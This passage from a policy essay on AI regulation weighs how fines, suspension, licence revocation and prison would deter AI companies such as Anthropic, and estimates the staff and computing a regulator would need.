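Finding a violation will not deter a company if the penalty is too small. Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion in August, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), and had reached $81 billion by November, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). These figures project recent sales over a full year, but the EU's maximum fine depends on the previous financial year's turnover, which can be much lower for a fast-growing company.

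Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 as $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion. The third-quarter figure comes from media reports. If fourth-quarter revenue matched it, Anthropic's revenue for the year would be $49.9 billion.

| Yearly revenue | Time to earn $1 million | A 3% fine |
|--|--|--|
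| $65 billion (August rate) | 8.1 minutes | $1.95 billion |
| $81 billion (November rate) | 6.5 minutes | $2.43 billion |
| $49.9 billion (2026, if the fourth quarter matches the third) | 10.5 minutes | $1.50 billion |

Basing the fine on revenue rather than profit makes it harder to avoid. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion. A fine set as a percentage of its profit would have been zero.

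Whether a fine deters a company depends on what it gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose a company takes in $65 billion a year, or about $5.4 billion a month, and waiting a month for a licence would cost it a tenth of that month's revenue, or $540 million. A single $1 million fine would not make it wait even if it were certain to be caught. A fine of $1.95 billion would, if the chance of punishment were above 28 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, the fine would have to exceed $5.4 billion. California can fine a company for each violation, but it would take hundreds of violations to reach the cost of waiting in this example.

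Suspension can cost a company far more than a fine. If the same company had to stop all sales, it would lose about $178 million a day, and after 11 days its losses would exceed the 3 per cent fine. Suspending a closed model also stops people from using it, whereas a company can pay a fine and continue. But suspension hurts customers who have done nothing wrong, including the defenders who lost access to Mythos in June. Suspension is therefore best suited to a continuing danger, while a fine is best suited to a late report or missing record.

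A threat to revoke a company's licence is less credible if hospitals and government agencies rely on its models, because officials might be reluctant to close the company permanently. ControlAI's proposal would let the regulator revoke licences, delete AI systems and seek criminal charges, but officials could not be sure they had deleted every copy of a system.

Prison can deter executives who would treat a fine as a business expense. But prosecutors have to show who knew about the violation, which is difficult when hundreds of people work on a model. The threat of prison could also discourage people from reporting violations. An OpenAI engineer who found the Medicare breach might have kept quiet if reporting it could have led to a colleague's arrest. A law could reduce this risk by reserving prison for deliberate violations and concealment, and by giving lighter penalties to companies that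 promptly report their own mistakes. None of these penalties would do much against an anonymous person abroad who had downloaded the weights.

### The staff a regulator would need

A regulator would need people who can test models, inspect data centres, investigate security breaches and bring cases to court. Placing five evaluators in each of ten companies would take 50 people. Inspecting 100 data centres twice a year, with four people spending two weeks on each visit, would take about 35 more. Keeping three people on duty at all hours to receive incident reports would take about 15. The total would be about 100 people, not counting anyone who designs tests or prepares prosecutions. The EU's AI Office has about 125 people for all its work.

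Specialists are also scarce. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go into the private sector, where pay is higher. A regulator could borrow staff from companies, but those staff might later have to judge their former colleagues or future employers.

The computing needed to search for incidents is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 chips. At that rate, the $13 million that AVERI hoped to raise for its work would last less than 26 days. A regulator could not afford to repeat such a search at every company, but it could require developers to pay for the search and keep the data, then check a random sample itself.

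In the United States, much of this work would probably fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests models under voluntary agreements. Wiblin suggests that Congress could fund its expansion through a spending bill. But Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House official, describes problems that more money would not solve. In 2026 the administration hired a CAISI director who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. Other staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the period after Anthropic announced Mythos, and could not communicate with other agencies.
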